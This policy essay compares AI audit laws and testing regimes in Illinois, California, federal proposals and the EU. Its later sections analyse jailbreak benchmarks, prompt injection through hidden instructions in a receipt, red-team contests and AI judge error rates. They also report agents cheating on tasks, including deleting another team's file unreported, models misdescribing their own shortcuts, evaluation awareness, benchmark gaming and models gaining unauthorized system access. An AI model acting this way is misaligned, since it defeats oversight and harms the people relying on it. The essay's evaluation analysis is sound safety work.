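Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. California and New York have similar transparency laws, but Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

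From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. This definition covers the chemical-weapons claim but not a leaked customer address.

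The developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on the same date or 90 days after it first meets the criteria, whichever is later. The enrolled text limits the compliance audit to section 10, which covers the framework, transparency reports, risk summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in another section. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also describes the audit as an audit of the framework requirements, while Levi and colleagues describe it more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations.

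The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules and explain any material deviations. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have both the responsibility and the power to carry out the rules. It must also describe the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

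Auditors need demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. They do not need a license or accreditation. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, though Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI.

The Act bars the auditor and the developer from holding financial interests in each other, including ownership stakes. It allows ordinary fees if neither payment nor the amount depends on the audit's result. The section sets no cooling-off period and no limit on the share of an auditor's income that may come from one developer.

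Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

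### California regulates the auditors

California has set rules for verifiers but lets developers decide whether to hire them. The governor approved two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations".

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the rules for designation. Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. Verifiers may accept reasonable market rates from those companies but may never agree to payment that depends on the result.

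The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider are failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, inadequate documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on a verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence. To avoid duplicate work, the agency must accept substantially similar audits where practicable.

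The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary. Nobody has to get an audit under the law to develop or sell AI in California, so the law's main reward is a possible advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action.

The first draft offered developers much more. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. The final version gives developers less reason to seek an audit, but a false pass from a verifier also does less damage.

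The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit from then on without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Registered auditors may not take on an audit if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules, and their licensing board will investigate complaints against them.

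An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, the kind of cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues propose. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

Federal policy relies on companies' promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord that Desai criticized for its missing definitions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary and says it also covers board oversight. When the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order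 and industry accord*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the agreed steps in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord remains nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

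The order of these deadlines is odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit against. An early start could be useful if the auditor points out weak standards before the company adopts them. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want to separate auditing from consulting.

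### Company rules or model behavior

The Illinois Act requires an audit of whether a company follows certain rules, many of which the company writes. News coverage of these measures can give the impression that auditors will test the AI models themselves. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* refers to "independent inspections of AI systems."

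The developer with the chemical-weapons claim might promise in its framework that chemists will spend 200 hours attacking the chatbot before each release. If they stopped after 20 hours, the Illinois auditor should find and report the shortfall. If the developer had promised only "appropriate testing", the same 20 hours might pass. The auditor can finish either audit without asking the chatbot a question. The Act gives auditors access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, but it does not expressly provide for tests on the model. It also penalizes developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less.

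Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor checking compliance with that section might have to go further and ask whether the public claim about chemical weapons is true. A demanding auditor could decide that this requires new tests, though a less demanding one could accept the developer's results, since the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

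The final wording of California's SB 813 likewise defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created standards for AI systems and models themselves, with a higher tier for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum. The law still requires the agency to consider whether verifiers can assess a system's risks in operation, though an audit of internal controls may make little use of that skill. A designated verifier can also test a model's behavior, but only if the developer volunteers for it.

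An audit of company rules is still useful because it can reveal problems that no product test would, such as staff skipping most of the promised attacks or a manager overruling the safety team. Such findings also help outsiders judge how far to trust the developer's own test results. But, like a management-system certificate, the audit provides only indirect evidence about the chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues ask for both kinds of evidence. Legislators have adopted parts of their proposal on access, competence and payment, but have not required the tests that would connect an audit to a model's behavior. Illinois could partly fix this by requiring auditors to repeat a sample of each developer's safety tests on the model that customers use, as an AAL-2 auditor would.

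## The case against relying on private certificates

Supporters of accredited certification and of deep-access audits both expect buyers and governments to rely on a private verifier's conclusion. Skeptics think this would be a mistake, for two reasons. Some say certificates are premature because nobody has agreed what to check AI systems against. Others would object even if the criteria existed, because they want a public authority to do the checking or to control whoever does it. Someone can hold the first view without the second. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, cited the lack of criteria in arguing against a new state law.

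### Nothing agreed to attest against

The law was AB 1405, which creates California's register of AI auditors. Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of a July 2025 state senate hearing, reports that the Chamber strongly opposed the bill. The Chamber's witness called it premature because AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. The witness warned that a register without these would encourage uneven audits and "breed distrust."

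The worry makes sense if people read registration as approval. Two registered auditors could examine the online shop's agent using private checklists of very different rigor, and the shop would find both names on the same official list. AI auditors had no equivalent of accountants' detailed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, although a supporter of the bill compared registered AI auditors to auditors of financial statements.

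The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, so it has a reason to prefer delay, but people who would gain from more auditing describe a similar gap. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance and related fields. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need, how to apply it, and who should accredit them. Some felt that standards often narrow assessments in practice. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these opinions are, but they do show that the profession had not settled its entry requirements by mid-2025.

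The leading developers take a milder version of this view. According to the *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier AI companies, outside assessment complements a company's internal safety processes but does not replace them. Internal teams know their systems far better. Few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure work, and without technical standards they design their tests differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

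The Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes between outsiders who confirm the developer's own assessment, those who test the model by other methods, and those who add expertise the developer lacks. The last group mostly doesn't evaluate the developer's safety claims. A company that hired biologists to help design a test for bioweapons risk could truthfully announce that third parties had taken part in its assessment, and a reader might assume they had evaluated those claims.

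The Center for Democracy & Technology does not sell AI models and broadly favors outside assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists eight conditions for effective assessment and warns that badly designed schemes could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

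The Center for Democracy and Technology's companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), describes why agreed criteria are hard to write. Evaluations often fail to measure what they are meant to, and it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. There is also little agreement on which risks matter most. A committee could settle that disagreement by compromise, but it would still need valid tests.

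### Why the other two camps would start anyway

Supporters of accredited certification see the same gap but draw the opposite conclusion. Desai, for instance, wants minimum qualifications for assessors written now. Supporters argue that standards improve when people use them and discover what is missing. AIUC already revises its standard every quarter. Postponing registration also would not stop companies from hiring outside assessors and advertising the results, since the companies behind the White House accord have already promised to hire auditors.

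Brundage and colleagues can also answer that an auditor doesn't need an agreed pass mark to report something useful, such as "We attacked this system for three weeks and found the following." The Frontier Model Forum itself gives a reason to invite outsiders in early. It says that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in how staff implemented a test, or results that change with small differences in wording.

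The prematurity objection is therefore strong against a certificate that an agent is safe, but much weaker against a test report with a clear scope. It also has limited force against AB 1405, which registers auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. An amendment the bill's author accepted at the 2025 hearing would have made auditors document their claims about how well their methods work, a modest start on building the evidence the Chamber said was missing.

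### How a weak certificate can do harm

Skeptics argue that a weak certificate can leave a buyer worse off than no certificate, even as a stopgap while the standards mature, because a buyer who sees one may stop checking. This problem is usually called false assurance.

Suppose that 100 shops each plan to buy a different customer-service agent, and that 20 of the agents leak data. Without certificates, every shop runs a week-long trial. The trials catch half of the leaking agents, so 10 shops buy a bad one. Then a certifier arrives whose tests catch only 8 of the 20, and the other 12 receive a false pass. The outcome depends on what the shops do next:

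| Certifier catches | Shops still run trials? | Shops that buy a leaking agent |
|---|---|---|
| No certifier | Yes | 10 |
| 8 of 20 | Yes | 6 |
| 8 of 20 | No | 12 |
| 15 of 20 | No | 5 |

The figures are invented, and the second row assumes that the trials catch half of whatever the certifier missed. In this example, a weak certificate does harm only if buyers give up more checking than the certifier supplies. A small shop that never had the skill to run a trial has no checking to give up, so even a poor certificate might help it, whereas a bank with its own security team has more to give up.

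Some evidence from other fields suggests that people do relax in this way. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event more often than students who had no aid. The experiment supports the mechanism quite directly, but watching a simulated cockpit is very different from choosing a supplier, where several people may have weeks to ask questions.

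Medical screening is a closer comparison in one respect, because a wrong all-clear resembles a false pass. In their review *False-negative results in screening programmes*, Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues (2000) concluded that wrong all-clears might delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer, but found little evidence about their psychological effects. Neither work measured how buyers respond to certificates. False assurance is a plausible risk for AI, but its size is a guess, so we can't assume that it outweighs the benefit of a moderately good test.

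Supporters of private attestation would reduce the risk by telling buyers what a certificate covers. If it lists the excluded attacks and the exact version tested, a bank's security team has a reason to test what was left out. The AI Assurance Levels have a similar purpose. But a marketing department can shorten "AAL-1, limited assurance" to "independently audited", and most customers will read only that.

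### Government as the tester

Better criteria and clearer labels would not satisfy people who think public authorities should do the checking. A government tester does not need the developer as a client. It may also know things that a private laboratory cannot. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessors can be particularly helpful in classified areas where developers lack data or expertise.

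The United States already has such a tester, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release.

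A government can also act on its concerns. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, which effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. A private certifier with the same concerns could only have refused to issue a certificate, which Anthropic did not need.

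The EU handles general-purpose models differently. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, including panel members, to do so. These experts advise a regulator and do not issue certificates for developers to advertise. Governments need not choose between public and private testing, and the European technology-policy think tank interface wants them to build their own testing capacity while also funding a market of private assessors.

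### What the bills in Congress would do

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they divide the testing differently.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | What the government decides | Sponsors |
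|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Whether to block a dangerous model; it sets no binding safety standards | Rep. Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release | Sen. Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators placed inside AI companies | Safety standards, and whether a model that seems unacceptably dangerous may be released | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |

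Only the SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing, and most of its measures would start after 18 months. The other two would keep private verifiers but put them under a public authority.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original *FRONTIER Act* of July 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), under which the Commerce Department would license verifiers that are independent of the AI industry and have submitted adequate methods. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to disclose any limits on its access.

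Under the most unusual provision, a verifier loses its license if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards against catastrophe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier also loses its license if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Illinois, by contrast, sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

But the prematurity objection also applies to the bill. It calls safeguards "acceptable" when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No laboratory can currently measure either with much precision, and two licensed verifiers could disagree completely. Public control would give someone the authority to settle the disagreement, but they might not be able to settle it correctly.

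### A framework that the public could not read

Defenders of private attestation also reply that a public tester can be secretive, short of resources or exposed to politics. The White House's framework for testing frontier models illustrates much of this.

President Trump rejected a draft executive order on AI security hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, raised concerns. On 2 June, Trump signed a scaled-back version that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process in which developers could submit models for up to 30 days of government review before release.

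The White House met its 1 August deadline for an AI framework but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August, officials in Washington discussed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out developers of open-source AI, which gave the big companies a head start in preparing for the tests.

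The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the records. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld another 30 records in full on 30 October, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

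There can be good reasons to keep some of this secret, because the process measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and a published test could help an attacker or let a developer train for it. But officials could explain who decides, what kind of evidence they use and what right of appeal exists without revealing test questions. Outsiders currently cannot tell a rigorous review from a superficial one. Private schemes such as AIUC-1 at least publish their requirements.

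The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticizes the structure, because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models need review and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert can catch a mistake. Even a private certification scheme as compact as AIUC-1 has a separate auditor make the final decision.

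CAISI's position is not very secure either. According to Axios, its director, Chris Fall, took over after a predecessor reportedly lost the job within four days. In June, a House committee was still working on a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A developer's best-informed examiner could therefore lose its leadership or budget for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work, though this does not prove that CAISI has too few staff or that politics has changed a test result.

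As a compromise, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. As outside assessors, they could also catch an agency's errors.

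The arrangement would suit a classified test of whether a frontier model can attack power stations. It would not help the online shop much, because the shop's agent is unlikely to qualify for a federal review and the shop could not read a classified result. To find out whether the agent gives away customers' addresses, the shop would still have to test it or rely on a private verifier.

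## Whether testing can show that a model resists manipulation

Any laboratory, government or private, that tests the shop's agent has to attack it and count the failures. Even an accurate count supports only part of the company's promise, because statistical estimates have limits, attackers look for the worst case, and models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

### The resilience gap

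A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, presented a draft benchmark from MLCommons that measures how well models resist. For text models it works like this:

1. Testers send the model 1,200 prompts that could draw out a harmful answer, spread over 12 categories such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy.
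2. A second AI model acts as judge and decides whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. The share of answers that break no rule is the baseline safety rate.
3. Testers rewrite every prompt with each of a set of widely known jailbreak techniques and send the new versions to the same model.
4. The same judge labels the new answers, which gives the safety rate under attack.
5. Testers subtract the second rate from the first. The difference is the resilience gap.

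On average, the 39 text models gave safe answers 79.89 percent of the time at baseline and 60.07 percent under attack, so the share of unsafe answers roughly doubled. Every model was less safe under attack, and 35 fell by at least one grade on the benchmark's five-grade scale. In the privacy category, the closest to the shop's concern, the share of safe answers fell from 85 to 64 percent.

A buyer can't use these results to choose a product, because the testers used only models with publicly downloadable weights and published the scores without naming the models. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with results that name the models and a more accurate judge. Version 0.7, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, dealt with the testing method. Testers start from a classification of attacks so that they can show which kinds they covered. In June, MLCommons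 still listed version 0.5 as its draft release.

The classification matters because the size of the gap depends heavily on which attacks the testers pick. Goel and colleagues found that their two most effective techniques did a lot of damage and the least effective did almost none, yet the score gives every technique equal weight. A tester could therefore shrink the gap by adding weak attacks, without changing the model. Models are also vulnerable to different techniques, and all but one of the techniques lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points.

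The benchmark covers only attacks that the user writes. When a fraudster uploads a receipt with hidden instructions, the attack arrives in material that the agent reads while doing its job. Security researchers call the wider category prompt injection. An agent could resist jailbreaks well and still follow the instructions hidden in the receipt.

### A judge that makes mistakes

The benchmark uses an AI judge because human experts cannot read tens of thousands of answers for every model. When Goel and colleagues checked the judge on a small set of answers with known labels, it rated 17.1 percent of the unsafe answers as safe and 29.7 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. They consider the judge too inaccurate for a finished benchmark but stable enough to sort models into grades.

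Errors of this size could distort the measured gap. Suppose only 19 percent of the answers under attack were unsafe. A judge with these error rates would correctly flag 83 percent of those and wrongly flag 30 percent of the rest, so it would flag 40 percent of all the answers, the same figure the benchmark reported. But at baseline the judge flagged only 20 percent of all answers, so it must have wrongly flagged fewer than 30 percent of the safe ones. It probably wrongly flags more answers when the prompts are strange, so part of the measured gap may come from the judge's errors.

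This calculation is rough because the answers in the check may have differed from those in the main test. An imprecise judge is enough to show that jailbreaks work, but a certifier who wants to require that a model be "at least 75 percent safe under attack" needs a precise one. Otherwise, the verdict could depend more on the judge than on the model.

### What 5,000 clean conversations prove

Now suppose the judge is perfect. A laboratory runs 5,000 simulated conversations with the shop's agent, on the scale of AIUC-1's adversarial tests, and the agent leaks nothing.

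The true leak rate could still be above zero. If the agent leaks in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in 5,000 is (1 − *p*)^5000. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/5,000, or 0.06 percent, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher leak rate, the laboratory would have had a more than 95 percent chance of seeing at least one leak, so statisticians call 0.06 percent the 95 percent upper bound.

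Whether 0.06 percent is reassuring depends on how many people use the system. The table shows two hypothetical cases, a shop with 2,000 conversations a day and a large chatbot service with ten million.

| Conversations tested, with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | What the bound still allows at the shop | What it still allows at the large service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | About one failure a day | 6,000 failures a day |
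| 100,000 | 0.003% | One failure every 17 days | 300 failures a day |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | One failure in about 14 years | One failure a day |

These are upper bounds on the plausible number of failures, and the true number may be far lower. A few failures in the test raise the bound quickly. If the agent leaked twice in 5,000 conversations, the best estimate of the leak rate would be 0.04 percent and the upper bound would be about 0.13 percent.

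The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, an assumption a laboratory can easily break. If the laboratory wrote 50 scripts and ran 100 slightly different versions of each, an agent that resisted one version of a script would probably resist the other 99. In the extreme case, the laboratory has effectively run only 50 trials, and the upper bound is about 6 percent, a hundred times higher than 5,000 independent trials would give.

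The conversations also have to resemble real use. A laboratory can come fairly close for honest customers by modeling its simulated customers on a random sample of the shop's own records, including the typing errors and changes of subject, but it has no such sample of future attacks.

### An attacker chooses the conversation

An average failure rate is a poor guide to how the shop's agent will handle a determined fraudster. The agent might leak in one conversation in a million and still leak every time to someone who has found the right approach and can repeat it all day. Goel and colleagues decline to treat their scores as a measure of risk for a similar reason, which is that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

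Public contests give some idea of what determined people can do. The AI security startup Gray Swan invites people to attack AI models for prize money. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, includes a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts.

Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded at all. Some of the other 3,329 may have given up early, but the result should still worry a buyer who relies on a clean test report. A laboratory that employed one of them as its tester would have found nothing wrong with any model that person attacked.

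OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break, with 0.3 percent of attempts succeeding, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4 percent. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 231 messages to the first model and within six to the second. Even 231 messages is not many for someone who expects to make money. Real attackers learn from their failures, so a skilled one may need fewer messages, while an unskilled one may never succeed.

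A verifier could report how much an attack costs instead of how often attacks succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. Safe makers have long used a similar measure, the number of minutes a safe withstands someone with tools. A shop, for example, could compare such a cost with what a customer's address is worth to a thief. But the cost reflects the best attack the testers found, and it drops once somebody finds and shares a cheaper one.

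### How far systems differ

A test can show that one agent is much worse than another, but it cannot prove that an agent is safe. Gray Swan launched its tracker in early December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers repeat every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

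| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, a difference far too large to be chance. Google developed three of the seven models, and their cheating rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so the developer is a poor predictor of a model's behavior. A software company could change its agent's behavior a great deal by replacing one Gemini model with another.

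Smaller differences between models deserve less trust. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and that all of them sometimes took shortcuts that the rules banned. The rates ran from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. With that many runs, chance could explain the difference between Mythos Preview and Claude 4.7 Opus, at 9.1 percent, but probably not the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4. When the testers asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. A verifier therefore has to read the record of what an agent did rather than rely on the agent's own account.

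For the shop, the most relevant test would use models set up as working assistants. TELUS Digital, which sells AI testing, ran such a test on 34 models with more than 620,000 attacks. Attacks involving privacy, fraud and cybersecurity were among the most successful against nearly every model. On average, attacks succeeded 19.9 percent of the time against models that reason before they answer and 55.1 percent of the time against the others.

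Those rates are many times higher than the 2.8 percent in Gray Swan's contest, but the two tests used different attacks, models and definitions of success, so nobody can tell from the figures which test was harder. The claim "resists 97 percent of attacks" on an agent's certificate has no clear meaning unless the certificate also identifies the attacks and how the testers scored them.

### Long conversations

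Much of this testing consists of one message and one reply, although customer service conversations are usually longer. AILuminate, from MLCommons, covers only single-turn conversations, so it leaves out hazards that develop over repeated exchanges.

Cisco (2026), another company that sells AI security, attacked 15 models with both single messages and multi-turn conversations, and found that one result did not predict the other. The attackers' success rates in the two tests differed by 55 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite. A buyer who compared these two models only on single messages could easily choose the wrong one. Because the difference can go in either direction, a verifier cannot make up for a lack of multi-turn tests by subtracting a standard amount from a single-message score.

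Cisco tested models against persistent attackers. An agent's behavior can also change over a long conversation when nobody is trying to change it, for example when an honest customer is three hours into a muddled complaint. This is usually called drift. One plausible cause is that the company's instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model is working from. Another is that the software around the model may shorten or drop older messages to save space. A high failure rate under a multi-turn attack is weak evidence about drift, because the attacker was pushing the model towards failure at every step.

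A large test can contain very little evidence about long conversations. If only 40 of the laboratory's 5,000 clean conversations ran past 200 messages, the upper bound for conversations of that length is about 7 percent, not 0.06 percent. The laboratory would learn more if it varied the length deliberately, for example by asking for the neighbor's parcel at the 5th, 50th and 300th message, in 1,000 conversations each. If the agent never leaked, the bound would be 0.3 percent at all three lengths. If it leaked only at the 300th message, the laboratory would have found drift.

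### When a model recognizes a test

All these calculations assume that the agent treats the laboratory's customers as it treats real ones. The assumption fails if the agent can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and is more careful as a result.

A pass is evidence that an agent is good only to the extent that a bad agent would have been more likely to fail. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 customer-service agents, 200 leak data. The other 800 always pass the test. Leaking agents that don't recognize the test fail it 90 percent of the time, while those that recognize it behave well and pass. The second column of results is for a much more thorough test, which catches 99 percent of the leaking agents that don't recognize it.

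| Leaking agents that recognize the test | Leaking agents among those that pass, 90% test | Leaking agents among those that pass, 99% test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 2 of 802 (0.2%) |
| Half | 110 of 910 (12%) | 101 of 901 (11%) |
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds in general. The extra work removes nine-tenths of the false passes when no agent recognizes the test, but it barely helps when half the leaking agents do. If all of them recognize it, the buyer learns nothing from a pass, however many conversations the laboratory ran.

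Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehavior the assessment had missed and suspected there was more.

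Training can produce a similar problem even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. This version of the prematurity objection is stronger against claims about loss of control than against the shop's narrower claim, since people at least agree on what counts as a leaked address.

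Conversely, a model can mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Four incidents cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that a model's good conduct in the real world may depend on whether it believes its surroundings are real.

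A verifier can reduce the problem by making tests harder to tell from ordinary work. The shop could add fictional customers with realistic names and order histories to its live database and check whether the agent gives their details to anyone else. The verifier could also compare the agent's error rates in tests with those in real conversations. If the agent makes small mistakes, such as skipping an identity check, much more often with real customers, then tests that found no leaks deserve less weight.

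### What a skilled reviewer could not rule out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much an outside expert can establish about a claim concerning a model's whole character. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It supported this with separate claims, including that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and that severe misalignment affecting all their behavior was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

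*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. METR worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called its own review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

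Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

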